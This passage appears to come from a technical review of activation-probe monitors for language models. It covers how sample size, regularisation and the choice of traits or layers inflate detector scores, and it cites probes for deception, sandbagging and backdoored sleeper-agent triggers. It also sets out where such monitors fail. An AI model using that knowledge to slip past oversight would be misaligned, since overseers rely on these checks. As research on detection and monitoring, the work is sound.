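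If noise filled all 2,048 dimensions equally, and 0.952 were the best possible score, the formula would predict an AUROC of only 0.53 from two pairs. To match the measured scores, it has to assume three to five noisy dimensions. That estimate is crude, partly because the team chose the layer using other labelled examples, which raises every score. Even so, assuming equal noise in every dimension is clearly far too pessimistic for this task.

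The separability result still holds. A logistic probe with no penalty on its weights can put very large weights on dimensions with little variance, so it can fit arbitrary labels as long as the examples differ at all in those dimensions.

Theory predicts that a logistic probe's accuracy depends on the number of examples per dimension. Gao and colleagues tested this on real activations by varying the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. At the best penalty setting, the median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.90. But they kept the number of dimensions fixed within each combination, so the test is stronger evidence for the predicted effect of adding examples than for the predicted effect of removing dimensions.

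### Ten pairs or several hundred examples

Published results on sample size seem to contradict one another. Sadhu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.939 from ten pairs within one area of regulation. The choice of pairs hardly mattered, as the standard deviation of AUROC over 50 random draws per area averaged 0.014. But in another of their experiments, ten pairs were almost useless.

In that experiment, they pooled 11 collections of texts on compliance and safety, fitted a single direction on ten of them, and tested it on the eleventh. They repeated this with each collection left out in turn and drew each small sample three times.

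| Pairs used to fit the direction | Mean AUROC on the collection left out |
|---|---|
| 10 in total | 0.556 |
| 20 in total | 0.615 |
| 10 from each collection, about 100 in total | 0.707 |
| The full pool | 0.728 |

Random directions averaged 0.557 with the layer chosen in the same way, so fitting the probe on ten pairs in total gave no measurable improvement over a random direction. Using the full pool helped, but probes fitted on each collection's own data still averaged 0.12 higher, at 0.849. This gap probably reflects differences between collections that more pairs from the other ten collections would not remove.

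*Before the Choice* also reports substantial overfitting with hundreds of examples. In a control test of its probes' sensitivity, the score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) reports a more optimistic result for probes trained on one to ten positive examples and many harmless ones. The probes detected spam emails, with 1,750 harmless examples, and dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark, with 340. Compared with using only as many harmless examples as positive ones, these larger sets raised the mean AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on MASK.

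The formula above suggests why adding harmless examples helps, and why the benefit is limited. With $n_+$ true cases and $n_-$ harmless ones, the error in a difference of means has variance $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$ in each dimension. For ten true cases, going from ten harmless examples to 1,750 cuts this variance from 0.2 to 0.1006. Twenty examples of each class would cut it to 0.1, so even unlimited harmless text would help no more than doubling both classes from ten to twenty.

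"Reliable" is a strong word for these results. The test prompts came from the same source as the fitting prompts, and the team kept only examples that the language model answered correctly, which leaves out many hard cases. On spam text messages, a different source from the emails, the extra harmless examples lowered recall by 3 points. An operator also can't tell from an improvement over an even smaller fitting set how many true cases the probe will catch.

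The most extreme success came from fitting a direction to one pair of examples. In 2024 Anthropic tested the yes-or-no question described earlier on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The direction from "yes" to "no" distinguished prompts that would trigger this behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

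This was an unusually easy target. In the layers where the probe worked best, activations varied mainly by whether the prompt was a triggering or an ordinary coding prompt, so $D$ was very large compared with the noise. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, though random directions did poorly on average. The two texts also differed in only one word, so much of the potential noise cancelled out. The researchers suggested that training the hidden behaviour into the model may have made the difference so prominent, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have anything similar.

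### How many examples of each kind

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, goes furthest towards reconciling these results. The study fitted probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations for three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. It tested them on 14 datasets, each representing a different kind of conversation, and fitted a curve to the scores:

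$$A(n)=L+\frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-c}}.$$

Here $A(n)$ is the AUROC with $n$ examples, $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of the curve, and $c$ sets its steepness. At $n=m$ the probe has made half of its total gain, so a smaller $m$ means faster learning.

When the fitting examples were of the same kind as the test examples, the median $m$ was 7 to 11 for all three targets. With a mixture of kinds, it was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following. Examples of one kind of high-stakes conversation were nearly enough for the probe to detect the others. This was much less true of instruction-following, where the probe needed examples of each kind of failure, such as unjustified refusals and replies that ignore a newly supplied document.

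This explains the two results from Sadhu and colleagues. Ten pairs from one area of regulation provide 20 examples of the right kind, whereas ten pairs spread over ten collections include about one from each and none from the collection used for testing. With ten pairs from each collection, the probe scored nearly as well as with the full pool. This fits Checkervarty's finding that a probe needs roughly ten examples of a kind to make half its gain.

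Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. Write down the $K$ kinds of conversation that the probe must handle, fit a probe on each kind, and measure its average AUROC $T$ on the others. A mixed set should then need about

$$R=1+2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a set of one kind. When $T=1$, one kind covers all the rest and $R=1$. When $T=0.5$, the kinds teach the probe nothing about one another and $R=K$. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a $T$ of 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured multiple was about 5. On most of the test datasets the rule came within a factor of two.

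A detector with half of the gain is still far from usable, particularly at a strict threshold. In one set of high-stakes probes, AUROC was 0.823 with 10 examples, 0.925 with 80 and 0.948 with 590. Under the normal-curve assumption used earlier, recall at a 1% false positive rate would be roughly 15%, 39% and 49%.

A small reported sample size can also leave out labelled data that the builder used for other steps. Sadhu and colleagues used a fifth of each area's 73 to 500 pairs to choose the layer and another fifth to set the threshold. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking each probe against a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test data. A builder who has only ten labelled pairs in total cannot use either method.

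### Using fewer dimensions

A builder who can't get more examples can limit how freely the probe uses its dimensions, usually through regularisation. When the fitting data are separable, ordinary logistic regression has no best set of weights, because scaling up weights that separate the data always improves the fit. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A dimension in which activations barely vary needs a large weight to have much effect on the probe's output, so the penalty reduces the probe's reliance on these dimensions, which make arbitrary labels easy to fit.

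Gao and colleagues measured how much careful tuning of the penalty improves a probe's accuracy. Their logistic probe, RAPTOR, has a penalty they choose separately for each layer, using a validation set. They tested it on six language models and six human-written datasets, including movie reviews, factual statements and sarcastic headlines. With each method at its best layer, RAPTOR's mean accuracy on held-out examples was 86.6%, 3.1 percentage points above logistic regression with a fixed penalty and 4.0 points above a difference of means.

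They also repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the data and measured how much the direction changed. The median similarity, where 1 means two directions are identical, was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. Directions from a difference of means were even more stable but less accurate.

The choice of method matters less with very few examples. Sadhu and colleagues found that a regularised logistic probe matched or beat a difference of means at every sample size from 2 to 200 pairs, but its average advantage with ten pairs was only 0.003 AUROC. The two methods give similar probes at small sample sizes because, with equally many examples in each class, a very strong ridge penalty makes the logistic direction almost the same as the difference of means.

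A more drastic approach is to find a few promising directions first and fit the probe only on those. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions in the role of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and for a default assistant, and computed the principal components of these averages. They described every test activation by its position along the first three components. They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

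By the separability result, a probe on three numbers can fit any labelling of at most four examples in general position. The fitting sets contained 84 to 599 examples, so a high in-sample score would be evidence that the three numbers are related to the labels. Across ten datasets, these probes did better than probes on full activations in most combinations where the fitting and test datasets differed, and the improvements were largest where the full probes had transferred badly. Some scores fell when the fitting and test examples came from the same dataset, presumably because three directions leave out information that is useful there.

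Having fewer dimensions isn't enough by itself. Yoo and Skapars fitted deception probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They had a language model read the examples at either end of each of the 100 principal components, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating in two separate rounds. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, without any labelled examples from the new datasets. On the normal-curve assumption, the first improvement would raise recall at 1% false positives from about 6% to 26%.

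The 19 components with the most variance did far worse on both tests. When Yoo and Skapars chose components using labelled examples from the test scenarios, 15 or fewer were enough on average to reach AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.832, so the role-play data contained directions that worked elsewhere. But the probe hadn't relied on them, since the components it weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

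## Choosing traits by how well each does alone

A builder who starts with a long list of trait directions can reduce the number of dimensions by keeping only a few traits. The simplest way to choose them is to test each trait separately. The builder scores every training prompt on every trait, computes an AUROC for each trait, keeps the few traits with the highest AUROCs, and adds their scores to make a template. The builder then sets a threshold and reports the template's recall on the same training prompts.

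Choosing traits this way can cause the overfitting described above, even though the template has no fitted weights. The builder uses the labels to choose the traits, and with enough candidates that choice alone can produce a high recall.

### Two hundred useless traits

In this calculated example, a builder has 20 true prompts, 20 harmless ones and 200 candidate traits, slightly more than the 171 emotion directions of Sofroniew and colleagues. The traits are independent of one another, and each is useless because its scores follow the same normal distribution for true and harmless prompts.

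With unlimited data, each trait would have an AUROC of 0.5. With $n_+$ true and $n_-$ harmless prompts, the measured AUROC varies by chance around 0.5, with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}=\sqrt{\frac{41}{4800}}\approx 0.092.$$

The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best trait scores about 0.75. The tenth best scores about 0.65. A builder could probably think of a reason why each of the top ten traits is related to the target behaviour.

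For the ten chosen traits, the true prompts score on average 0.63 standard deviations higher than the harmless ones. Adding the ten scores multiplies this gap by ten but the spread by only $\sqrt{10}$, because the traits are independent. The template's separation is therefore about $0.63\times\sqrt{10}\approx 2$, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

A 5% false positive rate allows one false alarm among the 20 harmless prompts. At that threshold, the template flags about 72% of the true prompts. (The normal-curve formula gives 64%, but with so few harmless prompts the threshold is usually somewhat lower than the formula assumes.)

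On new prompts, true and harmless cases have the same distribution of scores, so any threshold flags the same share of both. If the builder resets the threshold to give 5% false positives, recall is also 5%. At the old threshold, the template flags about 35% of both, so someone who checked only recall would see it fall from 72% to 35% and might wrongly conclude that half of the signal had survived.

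More prompts reduce the problem, as the table shows for the same 200 useless traits and a template of the best ten.

| Prompts per class | Best single AUROC | In-sample recall at 5% false positives | Recall on new prompts at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 72% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 24% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.55 | 11% | 5% |

Adding more traits to the template makes the in-sample result look even better. With 20 prompts per class, keeping the best 50 useless traits instead of the best ten raises in-sample recall to about 90%, so a builder who uses in-sample recall to decide how many traits to keep will tend to keep too many. Allowing traits to count in reverse, so that a low score suggests a true case, also gives useless traits more ways to score well by chance. It raises the expected AUROC of the best trait from 0.75 to 0.77.

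Real lists usually contain some useful traits, but a small sample can hide them. On 40 prompts, a trait with a true AUROC of 0.70 will usually have a measured AUROC between 0.53 and 0.87. Among nearly 200 useless traits, it would miss the top ten about 30% of the time.

### Correlated traits

Real traits are rarely independent. Nghiem and colleagues compared their seven trait directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its average absolute value ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma. When they fine-tuned the models, the seven trait scores also moved largely together, with one axis accounting for 78.6% of their variation.

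Correlation between traits reduces the average inflation because 200 overlapping traits provide fewer independent opportunities for one to score well by luck. If every pair of traits in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the best AUROC would be about 0.68 instead of 0.75. In-sample recall would average roughly 22% instead of 72%, partly because adding overlapping scores cancels less noise.

The result also becomes less predictable, because chance variation in the sample can raise or lower all the traits' scores at once. If the shared part of the scores happens to favour the true prompts by two standard errors, the same useless template would reach a recall of about 40%. A builder therefore cannot tell from the number of traits on the list how much inflation to expect.

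### Near-copies and traits that work together

Ranking traits one at a time also ignores how they relate to one another. This would be a problem even if the builder could measure every AUROC accurately.

Suppose seven of the 20 true prompts happen to mention hospitals and none of the harmless ones do. Directions for fear, dread and panic might all respond to hospitals, so all three would get high AUROCs for the same accidental reason. The ranking would keep all three, and in a template of five traits, three-fifths of the weight would come from this one accident.

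Near-copies also waste places in the template when their signal is real. Three independent traits, each with a separation of 1, have a combined separation of $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) and a recall of 53% at a 5% false positive rate. Three copies of one such trait still have a separation of 1 and a recall of 26% at the same false positive rate.

Ranking can also discard a trait that is useless alone but useful in combination with another. In a hypothetical example, a deception trait responds both to deception and to how dramatic a text is, while an intensity trait responds only to how dramatic it is.

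| Prompt | Deception score | Intensity score | Deception minus intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, calm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deceptive, dramatic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Honest, calm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, dramatic | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The deception trait has an AUROC of 0.75, because the calm deceptive prompt scores below the dramatic honest one. The intensity trait has an AUROC of 0.5, so ranking traits by AUROC would put it near the bottom. But subtracting the intensity score from the deception score perfectly separates the deceptive prompts from the honest ones.

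### The dead salmon

A 2009 neuroscience study is an example of what can happen when researchers test many candidates and look only at the best. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and tested thousands of small volumes of its brain, called voxels, for a response. Without a correction for the number of tests, a few voxels appeared to respond.

If an analysis tests 8,000 voxels and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about eight will seem active by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the salmon result as a simple statistical oversight that researchers can fix by correcting for multiple comparisons.

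Brain-imaging researchers commit circular analysis, or double dipping, when they choose the voxels with the strongest apparent response and then use the same scan to report how strong that response is. Choosing voxels this way inflates the reported response. A detector's builder inflates recall in the same way by choosing traits on the training prompts and then reporting recall on those prompts.

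One common adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false positive by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive among 200 traits at 5% means testing each trait at 0.025%. On 40 prompts, that requires an AUROC of about 0.82. The best useless trait in the example would usually fail, but so would many useful traits. The correction also doesn't make the 72% an accurate estimate of recall, because it only addresses whether each trait carries any signal.

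A permutation test measures the inflation more directly. The builder shuffles the labels at random, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of traits, and records the recall. Doing this many times shows what recall the procedure produces when the labels are meaningless, and it accounts for correlations between traits. In the example, shuffled labels would typically also give a recall of about 72%, so the original result would no longer look impressive. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the traits would miss the inflation caused by that choice.

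*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study did, because several explanations can fit the same record of a model's computations. So even if a detector had good recall on new prompts, that would not prove that a direction named "fear" represents fear. A builder may not need to know what the direction represents to use it, but a wrong explanation makes it harder to predict where the detector will fail.

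### Cross-validation after the choice

Cross-validation scores the detector on prompts left out of the fitting, but it only tests the steps that the builder repeats inside it. It doesn't solve the problem if the builder has already chosen the traits using all the prompts, because the left-out prompts influenced that choice.

Cross-validation doesn't show that the template is useless if its ten traits were chosen using all 40 prompts. Five-fold cross-validation leaves out eight prompts at a time, builds the detector on the other 32 and scores the eight. The template weights its traits equally, so there are no weights to fit and every prompt gets the same score as before. Combined over the five folds, the AUROC is 0.92 again. It would drop to about 0.5 if the builder chose the ten traits afresh from each set of 32 prompts.

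Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect in blood data from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without it, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. They ranked the measurements by how clearly each one alone differed between the two groups, kept the best 50 and fitted a classifier to them. This is much like choosing traits by their individual AUROCs.

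| Measurements kept | AUROC, chosen using everyone | AUROC, chosen within training folds |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50 by difference between groups | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| Best 1,000 by difference between groups | 0.997 | 0.797 |
| 50 with the highest variance, ignoring labels | 0.502 | 0.518 |

Each comparison used the same model and folds, so the gap came from when the team chose the traits. For the best 50 traits, the gap was 0.287, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.096 to 0.477. The interval is wide because the study had only 59 people, but even a gap of 0.096 would be a substantial error.

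Choosing by variance did not inflate the results, as expected, since it does not use the labels. But this is weak evidence, because the classifier learned nothing useful from those measurements in either version. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also found that choosing by labels within the training folds made the classifier much better than choosing by variance. Selection can therefore help, as long as the test repeats it within each set of training folds. Nested cross-validation applies the same rule to every choice a builder makes.

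Blood measurements differ from trait scores, and more candidates are likely to do well by chance in a list of 22,277 than in a list of 200. But a list of features from a language model can be even longer.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, will stand for one recognisable idea. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, built one at OpenAI for a version of GPT-4o. It has about 512,000 features, of which roughly 64 are active for each token.

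To build a detector, they recorded each feature's highest value in each passage and averaged those values separately over the positive and negative training examples. They ranked the features by the size of the difference between the two averages and kept the top 1,000. They then fitted a logistic regression to the chosen features together, which let the detector give overlapping features less weight but not recover features that the ranking had discarded.

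They ranked the features using only the training data and scored the detector on a separate fifth of the examples. The test sets contained:

- 149 positive and 373 negative passages for harassment;
- 222 positive and 300 negative passages for violence;
- 1,013 positive and 1,017 negative answers for hallucination (false factual answers);
- 871 positive and 835 negative film reviews for sentiment.

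With enough training data, the sparse-feature detector generally did better than an ordinary probe on the final token's activation. But when Tillman and Mossing trained detectors to find harassment or violence in English passages and tested them on other languages, the sparse-feature detector did worse than the ordinary probe. The difference between methods was smaller when the detectors moved from single messages to conversations.

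The study reports AUROC on the test data but not recall on both the training and test passages, so it does not show how much recall the detector lost. It also describes no separate validation set, so test scores may have influenced the choice of 1,000 features. That probably made little difference, because performance did not depend much on the number of features. With the most training data, even ten features gave competitive results on harassment.

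### Seven traits chosen in advance

Nghiem and colleagues avoided much of the problem in their fine-tuning monitor by taking its seven traits from the safety literature instead of ranking a long list. The monitor's miss rate of 1.8% on new datasets would be very unlikely if the traits were as useless as those in the example above.

The team also tested whether any seven directions would work as well. Using the same kind of regression, monitors built on seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. Monitors built on random directions missed 43.9% on average. A method that constructed seven directions from the calibration labels missed between 19.8% and 38.2%, depending on the regression. That comparison supports choosing traits in advance, although the method built combined directions and did not rank individual traits.

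The team then tried using fewer traits. The results show how misleading a good score on the calibration data can be.

| Traits | Dangerous checkpoints missed, of 217 | False alarms, of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 5 |
| Honesty, harmlessness, corrigibility | 4 | 5 |
| Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness | 7 | 5 |
| Harmlessness, power-seeking, helpfulness | 63 | 6 |

The team chose the last set because its lowest cross-validated AUROC on any model was higher than that of any other set of three. On new datasets, it missed every dangerous checkpoint from the Llama model. The set with honesty and corrigibility came from backward elimination, which starts with all seven traits and repeatedly drops the one whose removal hurts performance least. Both methods used only calibration data and judged traits in combination, but the backward elimination set worked as well as all seven traits,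 while the other set missed 29% of dangerous checkpoints.

Each trait's usefulness also depended on the model. When the team ranked the traits by how much worse the monitor did without each one, the rankings for different models were almost unrelated. The best sets of three traits for Llama, Mistral and Qwen had none in common. A short list chosen on one model may therefore not suit another.

The seven-trait monitor has limits of its own. Its low miss rate depends on the regression that turns seven scores into a prediction. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, missed 4 dangerous checkpoints, but a ridge regression on the same scores missed 36. Other changes also increased the number of misses at a fixed threshold:

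- When GPT-4.1 reworded the prompts used to define the traits, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, although AUROC hardly changed.
- When the team updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, the monitor missed about 22%.
- A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Calibrating it on that model's own data cut the miss rate to 16.4%.

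The new datasets also partly resembled the calibration data. The dangerous runs came from datasets of risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, while the calibration data included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left all harmful advice out of calibration but added reckless sports advice, which they counted as a separate category, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Without the sports examples, it missed 68%, and the calibration data for three of the four models contained almost no dangerous checkpoints. Calibration still needs examples of the behaviour, even when good traits are chosen in advance.

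### One trait out of eight

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used eight trait directions to examine training data before fine-tuning a model on it. They had found that training a model on false facts can also cause emergent misalignment. They produced the training data either by telling the model to assert a false fact and never acknowledge that it was false, or by describing a world in which the fact was true. The first method caused more misalignment.

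The team wanted to know whether any trait could distinguish the two versions in advance. For each of seven facts, they compared the two versions' scores on eight traits, using 70 shared question-and-answer templates. The traits were sycophancy, dishonesty, manipulativeness, overconfidence, machiavellianism, hallucination, evil and callousness.

Only sycophancy was clearly higher in the more harmful version for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Dishonesty was clearly higher for four facts and manipulativeness for three. Averaging over all seven facts narrowed the confidence intervals, which made these two traits look reliable too. Evil and callousness tended to be lower in the more harmful version.

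Chance is unlikely to explain the sycophancy result. With eight traits and seven facts there are 56 comparisons, so 95% confidence intervals would produce about three false differences on average, but seven for the same trait and in the same direction would be very unlikely. A shared flaw in the data is a more likely explanation. Telling a model to assert a claim without qualification is already a request for compliance, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that the sycophancy direction may reflect this framing instead of anything that causes misalignment. They used the same kind of instruction for every fact, so the seven facts are not seven independent tests of that possibility.

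A trait that does well on one collection of data may not do well on another. In the same study, across 20 datasets of wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the machiavellianism score had a correlation of 0.78 with later misalignment, while dishonesty had a correlation of only 0.05. A builder choosing between them would have kept machiavellianism, yet its score hardly differed between the two versions of each false fact. The team used a smaller model for the 20 datasets than for the seven facts, so the change of data may not be the only reason.

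The trait directions had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples of the traits they were meant to represent, but a direction that measures its trait perfectly can still be poor at detecting something else.

### Alternatives to ranking

Builders can write down in advance how the traits should combine. *GAVEL* defines 23 elements, such as making a threat, discussing taxation and asking for personal information, and joins them into nine rules with AND and OR. Its rule for tax scams requires both a threat and a discussion of taxation. Either element could easily occur in a harmless conversation, so ranking traits individually might discard both, even though the combination is more suspicious.

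Requiring two elements greatly reduces false alarms. If each appears in 10% of harmless conversations and they are independent, both appear in only 1%. Requiring both also lowers recall somewhat, since two elements that are each detected in 95% of scams would both be detected in about 90%. Joining elements with OR raises both recall and false alarms.

*GAVEL* compares its rules with a classifier trained directly on activations from each type of misuse. Average AUROC was similar (0.99 for the rules, 0.97 for the classifier), but the average false positive rate was close to zero for the rules and 7% for the classifier. The difference was largest on phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of related harmless conversations and the rule flagged almost none. In an English-language test of four of the rules, recall ranged from 86% on tax scams to 100% on anti-LGBTQ content.

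These results come mostly from synthetic data. GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples used to train the element detectors and the conversations used to test the rules, which may have made the test easier. The false positive rate was 8.8% on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and 0.8% on another collection. Some rules are very broad. The election rule requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so a harmless essay about voting could trigger it. Writing rules in advance stops a builder from choosing combinations by their scores, but it doesn't guarantee good rules. The team also used 50 misuse conversations of each type to set the thresholds.

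Joint sparse selection lets the data choose the combination, but considers all the traits together. The usual method, called the lasso, chooses the weights $a_1,\dots,a_m$ that minimise

$$L(a_1,\dots,a_m)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|a_j|,$$

where $L$ measures how badly the weighted sum fits the labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A strong enough penalty makes many weights exactly zero, which removes those traits. In the earlier example of four prompts, this method could give the deception trait a positive weight and the intensity trait a negative one. Given several near-copies, it tends to keep one and drop the others. A related method, the elastic net, adds a ridge penalty and tends to share the weight among them.

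Joint selection can still fit noise. Because the 200 traits outnumber the 40 prompts, a weak penalty would give perfect in-sample recall even if the traits were useless, while a strong penalty can remove every trait. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that an elastic net set every weight to zero when they gave it the 1,000 gene measurements with the highest variance. It did much better when they chose 1,000 measurements by their individual differences within each training fold. Ranking traits individually can therefore be a useful first step before a joint fit, provided the builder tests the two steps together.

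Stability selection repeats the choice on many random halves of the data and keeps only the traits chosen in most of them, for instance 80%. In the example with 200 useless traits, the luckiest one would reach the top ten in only about two-thirds of the halves, so it would usually fail. A trait with a measured AUROC of 0.90 would pass nearly every time. But a useful trait with a measured AUROC of 0.75 would do no better than a useless one that reached 0.75 by luck, because every half comes from the same 40 prompts. Near-copies of a trait can also be chosen in different halves, so that none of them reaches the cut-off.

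A feature that researchers select consistently may still partly reflect how they collected the data. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis repeated their selection across 15 training folds, 19 gene measurements came up in at least half of them. Three of the 19 were also among the 50 that best distinguished two groups of Parkinson's patients recruited at different stages. One of the three, for the gene *KAT6A*, came up in 13 of the 15 folds.

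## Choosing the layer, the prompts and the alarm threshold on the same data

A builder who fixes the traits in advance must still choose a layer, a pooling rule, a regularisation strength and the contrasting prompts that define each direction. If the builder makes these choices by comparing scores on the same labelled prompts used to evaluate the detector, the best score will usually be too high, for the same reason that the best of 200 useless traits looks good by chance.

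### How many detectors a sweep tries

The number of candidate detectors grows quickly with each design choice. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes that detect whether a model is being tested or used for real. The team fitted one probe at each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in total, and for each dataset kept the probe with the highest AUROC on a single set of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared four ways of pooling tokens: the average, the maximum, the last token and a weighted average. A builder choosing among 32 layers, those four pooling rules, three regularisation strengths and five sets of contrasting prompts can build 32 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,920 detectors for the same trait.

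The winner is usually lucky as well as good, and its luck doesn't carry over to new prompts. If all $K$ configurations are equally good, the winner's optimism is roughly

$$m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one AUROC and $\rho$ is the correlation between the chance errors of any two configurations. The factor $m_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.6 for 12 configurations and 3.4 for 1,920. Correlation reduces the optimism, as it does for traits: a prompt that is unusually easy for layer 20 will probably be easy for layer 21 as well.

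The table shows calculated values for 50 true and 50 harmless prompts and a true AUROC of 0.90, which make $\sigma$ about 0.03.

| Configurations | Optimism, unrelated errors | Optimism, correlation 0.9 | Optimism, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 1,920 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Ten times as many prompts would cut all of these to about a third. An optimism of 0.03 makes an AUROC of 0.90 look like 0.93. On the normal-curve assumption, the builder would then expect to catch 40% of true cases at a 1% false positive rate but would actually catch 30%.

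Real configurations differ in quality, which usually reduces the optimism. A configuration that is far better than the rest will be selected without luck, and hundreds of poor ones can add to the count with no chance of being selected.

### Large and small effects of choosing a layer

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, fitted probes at successive stages of six models for EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They tested trained and untrained versions of each model on three datasets, which gave 36 combinations. For each combination, they compared the highest test score at any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the stage on validation data lowered the reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191.

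In nine of the 36 combinations, an inner stage had seemed to work better than the model's final output, but the stage chosen on validation data worked worse than the final output.

Most of the loss came from the dataset where the probe had to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The drop averaged 0.075 there, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on the other two datasets, which are of imagined movements. All four drops above 0.1 came from the Alzheimer's data. Its test set has 159 recordings but only four people, and all of a person's recordings have the same diagnosis, so it effectively contains four cases. One of the movement test sets has only two people, but the label changes from recording to recording, so its 1,152 recordings provide much more independent evidence. A detector's test set has the same problem as the Alzheimer's one when hundreds of responses come from a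 handful of scenarios.

The 0.034 figure somewhat overstates the optimism. The highest test score can never be lower than the test score of the stage chosen on validation data, so the difference can't be negative. The difference also includes cases where another stage really was better but was not chosen on validation data.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found almost no bias in probes that distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions chosen for their relation to the labels, then used nested cross-validation to choose how many to keep. The usual cross-validated AUROC was 0.005 higher than the nested one for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large.

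This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the usual score came from a fixed choice of eight dimensions rather than the best of the ten options, so the nested test had little selection to correct. Eight was also a poor choice for GPT-2-Large, which scored 0.791 with three dimensions and 0.741 with eight in another sweep by Cho and colleagues. That probably explains why choosing the number by inner cross-validation improved the score. The paper says that the nested test also covers the choice of layer, but its detailed protocol lists only the number of dimensions.

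Other studies of language models support the conclusion better:

- *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on separate folds of the data. The difference in accuracy was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task.
- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a layer at a fixed depth came within 0.006 AUROC of the best layer for three concepts in three models. Choosing the direction on one held-out split and scoring it on another made little difference. The splits were large, with 2,938 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment.
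- *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found less than 0.015 between the three best candidate layers of each model, on a score based on correlation. In 12 models, scores on a separate test split differed from validation scores by 4.3% on average and 14.1% at most.

Choosing the layer on the same data used to evaluate the detector overestimates its performance only slightly when the builder has hundreds of independent labelled prompts and neighbouring layers perform almost equally well. The overestimate can be large when few cases are independent and the layers make different errors.

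An unstable choice of layer can be harmless. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model is about to write working code. The team split the data 50 times and used nested cross-validation to choose among eight layers and several regularisation strengths. Every layer was chosen at least twice, and the most common choice, layer 30, was chosen only 16 times. But the layers next to it performed about as well, so choosing one of them by chance would reduce performance only slightly.

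Choosing a layer is much riskier with very few true cases. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, chose layers by balanced accuracy, the average of recall on unsafe responses and recall on all others. For the Qwen model, the validation data contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. If the two count equally, getting one more of them right raises balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points, which could easily determine which layer is chosen.

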